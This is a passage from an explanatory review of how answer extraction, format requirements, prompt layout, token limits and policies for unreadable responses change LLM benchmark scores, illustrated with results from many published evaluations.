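Many matching errors come from a few extra characters. Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems*, demonstrate their evaluation library, AuditKIT, on 100 sentences from SST-2, a benchmark for classifying film review excerpts as positive or negative. They first compared each normalised response with the label, then added a regex that extracts the label from the response and scored the same responses again.

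| Model | Accuracy without extraction | Accuracy with extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 93% | 93% |
| Llama-2 13B | 58% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 90% | 96% |

Without extraction, a response such as "The sentiment is positive." would fail the comparison with "positive". Llama-2 13B's score of 58 percent suggests it is barely better than guessing on a two-label task, but it could do the task about as well as the other models. Extraction also changed which model scored highest. The differences that remain after extraction are not statistically significant with only 100 sentences, so the test can't rank the three models.

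Pagadala and colleagues found a more dangerous version of the same fault. Their study examines whether a model corrects a wrong answer after receiving the right evidence. In a synthetic test with a small model, they compared 400 responses to a prompt that contained a wrong hint with 400 responses to one that did not. The strict parser counted 154 of the responses without a hint as correct and none of those with one, so the hint appeared to lower the model's accuracy by 38.5 percentage points.

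Reading the responses showed that every one the parser had rejected contained the correct answer followed by "[S1]", a source reference that the prompt had asked for. The parser had kept this reference as part of the answer. After "[S1]" was deleted, the same parser marked all 800 responses correct.

The model attached the reference more often when the prompt contained a hint, so the scoring error affected one group more than the other and looked the same as the effect under study.

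Strict matching can also reject correct answers that include units. In another part of the study, the strict scorer rejected 12 of 36 responses from Nemotron, an open model from Nvidia, although the model had received the decisive passage. A review by an AI system found that six of the 12 gave the right number with a unit or description, such as "115 students", where the answer list had only the number. Accepting them would raise the score from 24 to 30 out of 36. Pagadala and colleagues kept the strict scores and reported the adjusted ones alongside them, so readers can choose which to use. The review was not blind to the outcomes, so it is weaker evidence than a blind review.

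Deleting everything after the number would fix "115 students", but some units change the value. Arora and colleagues give the example of "$26.97 billion" and "26,974 million". The amounts are equal when rounded to the same precision, but a program that compares 26.97 with 26,974 would treat them as differing by a factor of a thousand. Their rule, which they tested on 100 questions about Nvidia's annual report, compares the first number in the response with the first number in the reference. An answer that begins "In fiscal 2023" would therefore be marked wrong even if the correct amount followed. Under this rule, two Llama models scored 38 and 41 percent. When a third Llama model judged the same responses for factual correctness, the scores were 83 and 87 percent. The models' true accuracy is probably closer to the judge's figures, though a judge can be too generous, especially to models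 from its own family.

String comparison sometimes works well. In their largest experiment, Pagadala and colleagues supplied passages that contained the answer and measured how often four models still repeated an earlier wrong answer. A judge model and a normalised string match both gave a rate of 9.1 percent. They disagreed on ten of the 1,843 cases, five in each direction. The prompt asked for a line beginning "Exact answer:", and the experiment looked for one specific wrong answer, so the string match was unlikely to fail.

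### Numbers in other languages

Because number formats differ between languages, a comparison rule written for English can create a false gap in scores between them. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) examined MGSM, a set of 250 GSM8K problems in English and ten translations. Several strong models seemed much worse at arithmetic in French than in English. GPT-5, for example, scored 97.6 percent in English and 80.0 percent in French.

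The parser came from the benchmark's page on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions. It looks for the word for "Answer" in the relevant language, deletes all commas from the text after it and takes the last number. If that number has a decimal point, the parser removes trailing zeros. These steps are reasonable for English. The table shows how they affect numbers written in other formats.

| Text in the response | Intended value | Parser's result |
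|---|---|---|
| 2.000 (French) | 2,000 | 2 |
| 12,00 (French) | 12 | 1200 |
| 10 000 (French) | 10,000 | 000 |
| ৭২ (Bengali) | 72 | ৭২ |

In the last row, extraction succeeds but matching fails. The Python pattern `\d` matches digits from any script, so the parser extracts the Bengali number. It then compares that number with "72" as a string, and the characters differ. Python's conversion from text to integers also handles Bengali digits, so comparing values instead of strings would have avoided the error.

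Peter and colleagues wrote a looser parser. It takes the last number anywhere in the response, treats two zeros after a comma or dot as the cents of a price and drops them, and converts Bengali digits. Using this parser on the same questions and responses changed French accuracy.

| Model | Kaggle parser | New parser |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4% | 91.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.4% | 91.2% |
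| DeepSeek R1 | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 91.2% | 91.2% |

The range across these five models shrank from 11.2 points to 1.2. None of their English scores changed. The largest correction was in Bengali, where Gemma 3 27B rose from 45.2 to 86.4 percent. Because the new parser also ignores the marker, some of the improvement may come from responses that lacked the expected word, and the test doesn't separate the two causes.

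Most of the remaining French errors came from mistakes in the questions. Peter and colleagues found translations that changed the problem, such as a German version that turned "every second glass" into "each additional glass". After they corrected the questions as well, GPT-5 scored 98.4 percent in French and 99.6 in English. Most of the original 17.6-point gap therefore came from faults in the test, not from the model's training.

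The new parser is safe only because every MGSM answer is a whole number. On a benchmark with decimal answers, "2.000" could mean two or two thousand, and the parser would need a way to determine which convention the response follows. Peter and colleagues warn that their parser needs revision before anyone uses it on another task.

### Checking whether two expressions are equal

In mathematics, whole-number answers are easy to match. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B lost only 0.8 points on GSM8K, where the answers are whole numbers. It lost 28.3 points on MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers include fractions, roots and intervals, and 25.8 of those points were lost in matching. Gemma-3 27B lost 0.8 points on GSM8K and 29.0 on MATH.

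Not all of this loss came from difficult expressions. One of the two failures that they print is a response from Falcon3-7B to a geometry problem with the reference answer 45. It ended with

`Final answer: \( \boxed{45} \)`

The formatting code around the number affects only the layout, but the scoring program marked the answer wrong. Math-Verify can read boxed answers, so the error may come from how the calling code passed the text to it.

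Developers who train models by rewarding correct answers depend on the accuracy of such programs, which they call verifiers, because every scoring error becomes a wrong reward. For this reason, He, Liu and colleagues compared five verifiers before training their mathematics models (*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, 2025).

After reading a small sample of results by hand, He and colleagues discarded two verifiers. The one from the Qwen2.5 project sometimes lost part of the answer, such as the exponent in $a^2$, and the one from the PRIME project occasionally stopped responding. They ran the others on a larger set of responses and checked the results against human judgement. They chose Math-Verify because the original MATH verifier and one from the DeepScaleR project accepted more wrong answers and rejected more correct ones. They give no error rates, so the comparison supports their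 ranking but doesn't show how reliable Math-Verify is. They add that it can still fail on unusual formatting and on problems with several answers.

The final procedure of He and colleagues tries the strict rule first. It parses the answer that follows the model's reasoning and accepts it if the resulting string equals the reference. Otherwise, it puts the reference inside `\boxed{}` and uses Math-Verify to check whether the two are equivalent. They call adding `\boxed{}` crucial because parsing a bare reference can change the expression, which can make the verifier misjudge even a perfectly formatted answer.

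In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how many of the PRIME verifier's rejections were wrong. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered each of more than 250,000 problems four times, and the verifier rejected 226,000 of the responses that contained a boxed answer. Two other language models then judged the rejected responses, and a response counted as correct only if both accepted it. They accepted 87,000, or 38.5 percent. Xu and colleagues checked 200 of these by hand and found one mistake.

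In *TinyV*, over 38 percent of the rejected responses suffer from this error, though the abstract gives the figure as a share of all the model's responses. The model wrote more than a million responses, so the 87,000 affected are less than 9 percent of the total, which is still a large error for a benchmark score. The study looked only at rejected responses, so it didn't measure false credit, which would raise a score.

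The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, for example "all real numbers" in one and an interval in the other. Formatting differences, such as missing spaces or different brackets, came second. Differences in notation came third, for example an interval in one and an inequality in the other. The same characters can also have several meanings. For example, "(2,5)" can be the interval from 2 to 5, a point in the plane or, in a French response, the number 2.5 in brackets.

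## How the prompt template changes answers and their readability

A prompt template can affect a score by changing which answer the model reaches, or by changing how the model writes that answer, which affects whether the scoring program reads it correctly. Suppose a model answers the clips question with a bare "60", which is wrong. After someone adds "Think step by step" to the template, the model reaches the right total but ends with "seventy-two clips", which the regex can't read, so its score doesn't change.

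To separate the two effects, an evaluator can freeze the responses and score them again with a more reliable reader, such as a person. Let $R_A$ and $R_B$ be the regex accuracies under templates A and B, and let $H_A$ and $H_B$ be the accuracies that the reliable reader gives the same responses. Then

$$R_B-R_A=(H_B-H_A)+\big[(R_B-H_B)-(R_A-H_A)\big]$$

The term in round brackets is the change in the model's answers, and the term in square brackets is the change in reading error, which covers mistakes in both extraction and label matching. If a new template lowers the regex score from 80 to 70 percent but the reliable score only from 84 to 82, the answers got 2 points worse and the other 8 points of the drop come from increased reading error.

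Separating a template's effect on answers from its effect on their readability depends on how accurately the reader judges the responses. If the reader is more lenient with responses to one template, that template will appear to produce better answers.

### Four prompts and a thousand responses read by people

Molfese and colleagues gave eight open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the 5,700 questions of MMLU-Redux, a corrected part of MMLU. They used four prompts:

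- Question only, which just asked for the correct answer.
- Fixed format, which added the instruction "Answer exactly as 'Answer: [label]'".
- Reasoning, which asked the model to reason first and then answer in that same format.
- Examples, which showed five solved questions before the real one.

Molfese and colleagues used a regex extractor that tried 18 patterns in sequence. They wrote the patterns after looking at sample responses, so the extractor was fairly careful. Four doctoral students read 1,000 of the responses, 250 per prompt, without seeing the reference answer or the model's name. Molfese and colleagues also scored all the responses with xFinder, a language model that another group had trained to extract answers.

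The agreement figures in the table are again corrected for chance. The accuracies are averages of the eight models' published scores.

| Prompt | Regex and people agree | People agree with each other | No valid answer, of 250 | Accuracy with regex | Accuracy with xFinder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed format | 97.9 | 98.7 | 5 | 57.7% | 57.9% |
| Examples | 97.3 | 100.0 | 8 | 60.3% | 60.7% |
| Question only | 90.7 | 98.2 | 16 | 57.8% | 59.7% |
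| Reasoning | 84.3 | 97.0 | 29 | 57.6% | 60.3% |

The agreement measure is Cohen's kappa, $(p_o-p_e)/(1-p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. If the four answer letters are about equally common, $p_e$ is about 0.25, and a kappa of 0.843 means the regex and the people agreed on about 88 percent of responses. The regex therefore misread about 12 in 100 responses to the reasoning prompt and fewer than 2 in 100 to the fixed-format prompt.

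Asking for reasoning raised accuracy by 2.4 points over the fixed format when xFinder extracted the answers, but made no difference when the regex did. The regex made more extraction errors on the responses with reasoning, and these nearly cancelled out the gain.

For some models, the regex scores even showed the effect of reasoning in the wrong direction. With reasoning, Llama-2 7B lost 5.4 points when the regex extracted the answers but gained 0.4 when xFinder did. Llama-3.2 1B lost 5.4 points with the regex and gained 0.6 with xFinder. The two methods nearly agreed on Qwen2.5 7B, which gained 3.1 points with the regex and 3.7 with xFinder. From the regex scores alone, one would conclude that reasoning helps strong models and harms weak ones.

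The 2.4-point gain may be somewhat too high. On the reasoning prompt, xFinder's agreement with people was only about 90, and its main mistake was assigning a letter to responses in which people found no valid answer. It also did very badly on contradictory responses that Molfese and colleagues constructed to test it. The reasoning prompt produced the most responses without a valid answer, partly because some reached the length limit, so xFinder had the most opportunities to give false credit on that prompt.

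The reasoning prompt required the same answer line as the fixed-format prompt, but its responses were the hardest to read. A format instruction is therefore not enough to make responses readable, at least for models this small. When the requested line is missing, the later extraction patterns accept a letter after the word "is" alone, so the extractor can take B as the answer from a sentence like "The tempting choice is B."

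Molfese and colleagues describe a trade-off between making a model's responses easy to read and letting it reason. Without a format instruction, accuracy measured with xFinder was 1.7 points higher across all subjects and 2.5 points higher in science and mathematics. In the humanities, where most questions test recall, accuracy was about the same with or without the instruction.

However, the examples prompt largely avoided the trade-off. It had the highest average accuracy and was almost as readable as the fixed format, because the model could copy the format from the solved questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the reasoning prompt was still about a point ahead.

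### Layout and the order of examples

Changing a prompt's format can change a model's answers even when the meaning stays the same. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) introduced FormatSpread, a tool that varies only capitalization, spacing, separators and the numbering of options. They tested ten random layouts on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks with Llama 2 and Falcon models. The median gap between a task's best and worst layouts was 7.5 points, and for some tasks it was over 70.

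Sclar and colleagues ranked the allowed options by probability, so there was no written response to misread and none of this gap is extraction error. When they had the model write a response and required it to begin with the right answer, the median gap rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. Some of the increase is probably extraction error, since a response starting "The answer is positive" would fail even if "positive" were correct. But some responses may have contained no valid option, and the test can't distinguish these cases.

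The scoring method may determine which prompt layout scores higher. In one task about stereotypes, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3 to 82.6 percent when Sclar and colleagues ranked options by probability. When they scored written responses, removing the colons lowered accuracy from 61.2 to 33.2 percent, though the two tests may have used different models.

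No layout was generally good, either. A layout that beat another on one model also beat it on a second model at most about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. When Llama-2 13B or 70B led the other by at least 2 points under one layout, it trailed by at least 2 points under another about 14 percent of the time.

Newer models are still sensitive to layout. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, studied 50 open models by measuring how combinations of words in a question affect the probability of the correct answer. In one of their examples, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template changed the model's answer from the right option to a wrong one. Larger models and models fine-tuned to follow instructions were less sensitive, and including examples in the prompt also reduced sensitivity. Their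 measure describes changes inside the model, so it doesn't show how many points a benchmark score would move.

An evaluator who includes examples in the prompt must also choose their order. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same 1,000 MMLU questions with the same five examples in five different orders. Accuracy was 35.8, 48.0, 51.0, 68.9 and 69.8 percent. The lowest score came from the order in which the examples appeared in their source, which an evaluator would probably use by default.

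It's unclear how much of this 34-point range is extraction error. The model saw the same examples, and so the same answer format, each time, which suggests that its answers changed. But Verma doesn't report rescoring the responses with a second reader. The test also covers only 5 of the 120 possible orders on one model, so the typical effect of reordering could be much smaller.

### When the template doesn't fit the scoring method

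Verma's earlier MMLU test, in which one set-up scored far below the others, shows an error of a different sort. Qwen3-14B scored similarly in these three set-ups:

- 77.2 percent with a chat template and no examples, with the answer extracted from written text.
- 75.2 percent with a chat template and five examples, also extracted from written text.
- 75.8 percent with a plain prompt and five examples, with the options ranked by probability.

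The 21.1 percent score came from combining the chat template with probability ranking. The program compared the probabilities of the answer letters at a position where the model might not have been about to write a letter. This isn't an extraction error, because there was no response to extract an answer from.

A score below chance is easy to notice. But in a repeat of the comparison, the mismatch lowered Llama-3.1 8B's score by 12.6 points and Mistral 7B's by only 1.6, and a reader who saw Llama's lowered score would probably think it was a weaker model.

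Templates can also conflict with the questions or with the extractor. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, describes an example of each. In SecEval, the general instruction was to "select the correct answers", but the wording of some questions suggested that only one option was right. Eight models gave only one option on 10 to 33 percent of the 927 questions that required several, and got no credit for those responses. A better extractor couldn't recover these points, because the responses are incomplete.

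In another case from the audit, the extractor took the first option letter in the model's explanation as the answer, which produced a 48-point gap from comparable models. Rescoring the saved responses could fix this reading error. The audit also found that some models misinterpreted a placeholder in CyberMetric's answer template. Removing the placeholder restored valid responses from all four models.

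The same instruction can work differently in two languages. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) asked models in English and Korean to put their final answer in a box. For Gemma-3 4B, the extractor failed on 13 percent of the English responses and 98 percent of the Korean ones. The researchers at first attributed this partly to the model's weaker Korean. After they improved the Korean extraction rules and rescored the responses, the failure rate fell below 15 percent for every model. Gemma-3 4B often hadn't followed the box instruction in Korean, but its answers were mostly readable. Rescoring hardly changed the rankings of models within each category.

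### Does a required format make models reason worse?

Many evaluators avoid extraction problems by requiring a strict format such as JSON, a notation in which each piece of data has a named field. A program can then read the "answer" field directly. But the requirement may change the answers.

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) was an influential early study of this risk. To keep extraction errors from distorting the comparison, the researchers used a language model to extract the final answers. They showed why this was necessary by scoring ordinary-text GSM8K responses with both the language model and a regex. The prompt asked for the phrase "The final answer is", and the regex accepted only digits directly after it.

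| Model | Accuracy with regex | Accuracy with model reader | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 82.5% | 86.0% | 3.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 46.9% | 55.7% | 8.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67.4% | 85.8% | 18.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 43.7% | 75.5% | 31.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.4% | 52.4% | 42.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 25.8% | 69.3% | 43.5 |

The regex would miss "The final answer is $460" because of the dollar sign, and would read "1,200" as 1. Gemini trailed Llama by 21 points when the regex extracted the answers, but led by almost 14 when Claude 3 Haiku extracted them. Tam and colleagues chose Haiku because it agreed best with GPT-4 Turbo, which had matched human readers on all 100 GSM8K responses that they checked.

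Using this reader, Tam and colleagues found that required formats often lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks. They concluded that parsing errors, meaning responses that broke the required format, were not the main cause, but their figures support this for only some models. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and on Last Letter, a task in which the model joins the last letters of several words.

| Model and task | Ordinary text | JSON | Drop | JSON responses with parsing errors |
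|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Last Letter | 70.1% | 28.0% | 42.1 | 0.15% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 76.6% | 49.3% | 27.3 | 0.13% |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 74.7% | 48.9% | 25.8 | 22.75% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, GSM8K | 86.5% | 23.4% | 63.1 | 60.07% |

Parsing errors can't lower accuracy by more than the share of responses they affect. They therefore explain almost none of the drop in the first two rows, where the model's answers must have got worse, but they could explain nearly all of it in the last two.

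The order of the fields made some answers worse. On Last Letter, when GPT-3.5 Turbo used a setting that guarantees valid JSON, it put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in every response, so it answered without reasoning first. Its accuracy fell below 2 percent.

Strict formats often helped on classification tasks. When Gemini 1.5 Flash had to choose among 49 diseases, it scored 41.6 percent in ordinary text and 84.9 percent with guaranteed JSON. Tam and colleagues suggest that the format keeps the model to the allowed answers, though they didn't test this explanation. A required format may improve both the answers and their readability on benchmarks with short labels and little reasoning.

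Later studies found that required formats lowered scores less, and for some models not at all. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) compared free text with four formats on ten models. On 500 problems from MATH, requiring a format lowered scores by an average of 10.1 points when their program did the scoring. When a small OpenAI model compared each response with the reference answer instead, the drop was 6.6 points, so about a third of the apparent drop came from the program misreading answers.

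They also reported how often the two scoring methods disagreed in the runs where the prompt only asked for the format. One can use these counts to calculate how many points below free text each format scored under each method.

| Format | Cost according to program | Cost according to model reader |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| XML | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| LaTeX | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| Markdown | 8.4 | 1.2 |

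Markdown appeared to be the most harmful format when the program checked the answers, but the least harmful when a model read them. The program rejected one response that gave "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" where the reference was "3,5,7".

All six open models that Lee and colleagues tested lost accuracy on average when they had to answer in a set format. Three newer closed models lost little or no accuracy when the prompt only requested the format. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored about a point higher on MATH in JSON than in free text.

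*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) reports a very different result for the same model. On the hardest MATH problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.7 percent in free text but 52.5 percent in JSON, although none of the completed responses had parsing errors. The results probably differ because the two studies asked for different amounts of text. Lee and colleagues' format had one field for reasoning and one for the answer. Fan's instruction was 1,774 characters long and asked for, among other things, the known values, the approach, and each step with a check. Fan found that many of Haiku's responses reached the output limit before they finished.

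GPT-4o mini lost 28 points in Fan's test even with enough room to finish every response, so length wasn't the whole explanation. Fan also wrote a plain-prose prompt that asked for the same analysis without JSON. Haiku lost only 8 points with it, so most of the loss came from the format, not the longer instructions. The stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89 percent either way. On the easier GSM8K, no format made a statistically significant difference for any of the four models. Fan argues that a format does harm mainly when the problem is already close to the limit of what the model can do.

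Evaluators can also enforce the format through constrained decoding, in which software blocks every token that would break the format while the model is writing. Lee and colleagues found that this raised the share of validly formatted responses from 55.7 to 92.2 percent, but accuracy was 55.7 percent with the constraint and 57.3 percent without it, compared with 61.5 percent in free text. They concluded that most of the loss comes from asking for the format, which lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, while the constraint lowered it by another 1.6.

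Verma reached the opposite conclusion using 200 GSM8K questions. Asking for JSON raised accuracy by 4.2 and 5.7 points on two models and lowered it by 3.4 on Llama-3.1 8B. Forcing JSON then lowered accuracy by 1.2 and 4.4 points on the other two models and by 25.3 on Llama. The difference may come from the questions, since Fan also found that asking for a format does little harm on GSM8K. Verma tested only three models, and one behaved very differently from the others, so the result is weaker evidence about models in general. It's still a good reason to test each model before forcing a format on it.

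The studies agree much more on the remedy, which is to let the model answer freely and convert the answer to the required format afterwards. When Lee and colleagues used a second request for the conversion, accuracy was significantly higher than when they asked for the format directly in 42 of 72 comparisons, and significantly lower in 2. In Fan's test, Haiku scored 82.0 percent when it reasoned first and wrote the JSON at the end, 54.3 percent when it did both at once, and 89.0 percent in free text. Tam and colleagues found that converting afterwards gave almost the same accuracy as free text for most models, but Llama 3 8B sometimes made mistakes during the conversion.

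## Responses with no readable answer

Converting a free-form answer into the required format works only if the response contains an answer. Some responses contain no answer, and others contain one that the extractor can't find. The causes need different remedies. The examples in this table are invented.

| Cause | Example | Could a better extractor help? |
|---|---|---|
| The response hit the token limit | "In May she sold 48 / 2 = 24. Together that makes" | No, it stops before the answer |
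| The model refused | "I can't help with that request." | No |
| The model gave several answers | "B and C both fit." | Only by choosing for the model |
| The model ignored the format | "So she sold seventy-two in all." | Yes |

More rarely, a model asks for clarification, summarises the question instead of answering it, or ranks the options, as in "C, D, A, B". In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) told their extractor to return no answer in these cases.

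### Running out of tokens

Evaluators cap the number of tokens in a response. A label for a film review fits into ten tokens, but a worked solution may need several hundred. To measure the effect of the cap, Verma had Qwen3-8B answer the 1,319 GSM8K test questions under seven limits, with the same prompts, greedy decoding and extraction rule.

| Token limit | Responses that hit the limit | Accuracy |
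|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.0% | 0.08% |
| 16 | 100.0% | 1.36% |
| 64 | 100.0% | 2.27% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

With greedy decoding, a longer response should begin with the same text as the shorter one, apart from small numerical differences. Nearly all of the 41.6-point gap between the 256 and 1,024 token limits therefore comes from stopping the model early. A score of 51.55 percent is less likely to be investigated than one of 0.08 percent because it looks like the ordinary result of a weaker model.

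A response that hits the token limit can still contain a readable answer. At 256 tokens, 40.8 percent of the responses finished. Even if all of those were right, at least 10.75 percent of the questions, about 142, must have been marked correct from a truncated response. Some of these responses had probably already given the answer and were adding a remark. In others, the extractor may have picked up an intermediate number that happened to match the correct answer. There can therefore be far fewer unreadable responses than unfinished ones, and an evaluator needs to record why each response stopped.

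Models that think before they answer need a higher token limit. When Verma turned on Qwen3-8B's thinking mode and kept the limit at 256 tokens, the model used every token on thinking each time and never gave a visible answer. Its measured accuracy was still 8.4 percent, which can only have come from text in the unfinished thinking.

Verma recommends testing higher token limits on a separate sample of questions until almost no response hits the limit and the score levels off. The right limit depends on the model, the task and the prompt, so a library's default may be far too low. A report should give the limit, the typical and longest response lengths, the share of responses that hit the limit, and the software's stopping conditions. In *PetriBench*, most models could write up to 128,000 tokens, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B could write only 8,192, so the limit may explain part of any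 score gap between the two groups.

*Beyond the greenwash* (Northen and Wang, 2026) tested whether models keep making ecologically sound choices under pressure, such as a quota or a threat of being shut down. The questions have no answer key, but a program still has to find the chosen option in each response. The standard test gave a model 16 tokens to choose. Under limits this tight, about 95 percent of the responses from two reasoning models contained no readable choice, because the models had spent their tokens on reasoning.

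Comparing the probabilities of the options instead only partly solved the problem. For the worst-affected models, it gave a valid choice on between 1 and 31 percent of questions. Northen and Wang then let every model finish its reasoning, asked for its choice in a fixed format through a second call, and asked once more if that failed. This raised the share of readable answers to between 96 and 100 percent for every affected model.

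The change also affected the study's main score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as a model chooses irreversible harm more often. Two models that scored 0.00 under the tight limit scored 0.173 and 0.136 under the new procedure, while a third stayed at zero. Some of the increase may come from the reasoning itself, which can change a model's choice. But an unreadable response can't count as a harmful choice, so missing answers can make a model look better on a test that counts bad behaviour, whereas they usually make it look worse on an accuracy benchmark.

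### What each policy assumes

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions with four options each. The extractor reads an answer from 900 responses, and 720 of those answers are correct. The score depends on what the evaluator does with the other 100.

| Policy | Calculation | Score | Implied accuracy on the unreadable 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 720 / 1,000 | 72.0% | 0% |
| Guess at random | (720 + 25) / 1,000 | 74.5% | 25% |
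| Exclude | 720 / 900 | 80.0% | 80% |
| Assume all are right | (720 + 100) / 1,000 | 82.0% | 100% |

Let $r$ be the share of readable responses, $a$ the accuracy among them, and $u$ the unknown accuracy on the rest. The accuracy over all questions is

$$\mathrm{Acc}=ra+(1-r)u$$

Each policy amounts to choosing a value for $u$. Since $u$ is between 0 and 1, the accuracy is between $ra$ and $ra+(1-r)$, or 72 and 82 percent here. The width of this interval, $1-r$, is the share of unreadable responses. The bounds hold regardless of why those responses were unreadable, provided the extractor read the other 900 correctly.

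The meaning of $u$ depends on the cause. If the model ignored the format, $u$ is the share of its unread answers that are right, and a person could find it by reading them. If the responses hit the token limit, $u$ is the accuracy the model would have reached on those questions with a higher limit. A refusal contains no answer, so zero is the natural value.

*PetriBench* counts unreadable responses as wrong. Its questions have whole-number or True/False answers, and when the answer marker is missing, the parser takes the last standalone value of the right type. A response that hits the length limit gets credit only if the parser finds the correct answer in the text produced so far. On True/False questions, this fallback can give credit for a "True" or "False" in the middle of unfinished reasoning.

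Counting unreadable responses as wrong can push a model's score below what guessing would give. DeepSeek V4 Flash had many more failed responses than any other model in *PetriBench*, and most of them had finished without giving a readable answer. On the hard version of one True/False task, which asks whether a step in a modelled system can never happen, it scored 34.0 percent, probably because of its unreadable responses. Random guessing would average 50 percent. The model still scored highest of the open models at all three difficulty levels, so its lead in solving the problems is probably larger than the scores show.

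*ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) describes random guessing as the standard fallback for multiple-choice questions, though *PetriBench* and *TRACE* show that not all evaluators use it. It treats an unreadable response as a blind guess, which makes sense if other models guess when they don't know. It also gives credit to refusals and adds noise. In the example, the number of lucky guesses has a standard deviation of about 4.3, so rescoring the same responses would move the score by about 0.4 points. Adding 25 correct answers directly gives the expected score without the noise.

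Nowak and colleagues' own method assigns an answer to every response. If their patterns find no final answer, the method takes the last sentence of the response and chooses the option closest to it in meaning. They report that this fallback is rarely needed. However, it would also assign an option to a refusal, so evaluators who use it should record how often it runs.

### Why excluding responses can mislead

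Wang and colleagues exclude unreadable responses, and their study shows when this is safe. They asked seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families the same questions from nine benchmarks, through both the chatbot's website and the company's API, which lets other software use a model. They ran every question five times by each route, in a fresh chat, and sent the paired requests within seconds of each other.

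Accuracy averaged 3.4 points higher through the API. The largest gap on a general-ability benchmark was 19 points, for GPT 5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande, which asks what a word in a sentence refers to. The systems also ranked in a different order, and the correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.52 across the benchmarks, where 1 means the same order.

The scoring policy can't explain the average gap. Wang and colleagues removed the website's formatting and used the same extractors for both routes. Only 71 of 102,048 responses then had no valid score and could be excluded. The researchers also checked by hand 1,280 responses that the program had scored as wrong or unreadable, and found that it had misread 17. They didn't check responses scored as right, so they couldn't have found wrong answers that got credit.

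The policy on unreadable responses could still matter for a single comparison. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the program extracted an answer from 98.0 percent of GPT 5.3 Instant's website responses and 99.3 percent of its API responses. The website responses scored 93.9 percent and the API responses 91.5 percent. Counting the unreadable responses as wrong would have lowered the scores to about 92 and 91 percent and roughly halved the gap.

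Excluding unreadable responses distorts scores most when hard questions produce more of them, which often happens if harder problems need longer reasoning. Suppose two equally able models face 600 easy and 400 hard questions, and each would get 90 percent of the easy ones and 50 percent of the hard ones right. Model A finishes every response and scores 74 percent. Model B writes longer responses and hits the token limit on 200 of the hard questions. Among its 800 readable responses, 540 easy and 100 hard answers are correct, so if the evaluator excludes the rest, it scores 80 percent, 6 points higher than Model A.

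Counting the unfinished responses as wrong gives model B 64 percent, which is 10 points too low. Replacing them with random guesses gives 69 percent. The bounds of 64 and 84 percent contain the right value but are too far apart to rank B against A. To rank the two models, an evaluator has to raise the limit.

Refusals create a similar problem. On AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions, Wang and colleagues' rules also exclude responses that the grader marks as not attempted. Under such a rule, a model could score 100 percent by answering only the ten questions it was sure of.

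This effect is hard to see in published results, because they rarely show how difficult the excluded questions were. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) provide a hint in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, where they asked models to predict how real people had answered survey questions. They compared each model with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among people with the same demographics. The table doesn't use a language model, so its accuracy should change between comparisons only if the set of questions changes.

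On the World Values Survey, the table scored 38.8 percent in six of eight comparisons. It scored 40.4 and 40.0 percent in the other two, which both had unusually many invalid responses. Dropping those responses probably left people whose answers were easier to predict. The evidence is weak, though. In the comparison that scored 40.0 percent, 85 percent of the responses were invalid and only 440 remained, so chance alone could explain the difference. On an American survey, the score in one comparison with many invalid responses moved slightly the other way, from 58.9 to 58.6 percent. Still, scoring a fixed reference on the remaining questions is an easy way to check whether exclusion has made a benchmark easier.

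### Asking again

Repeating a request is harmless after a failure unrelated to the response, such as a dropped connection. *PetriBench* repeats requests only in such cases. Repeating a question after an unreadable response is riskier, because the model gets a second chance that it would not get after a clear wrong answer.

Suppose that on each attempt at a question, the model gives a readable correct answer with probability $c$, a readable wrong answer with probability $w$, and otherwise an unreadable response. If the evaluator keeps asking until an answer is readable, the probability of a correct one is

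$$\frac{c}{c+w}$$

Suppose 35 percent of attempts give a correct answer ($c=0.35$), 15 percent give a wrong one ($w=0.15$), and the other half hit the token limit before giving an answer. Repeating the request until the answer is readable gives an accuracy of $0.35/(0.35+0.15)$, or 70 percent. But if the long attempts would have been right 40 percent of the time, the model with a high enough token limit would score only $0.35+0.5\times0.4$, or 55 percent. Retrying makes the score too high here because it replaces long attempts with short ones, which are more often right. If the long attempts were right more often, retrying would make the score too low.

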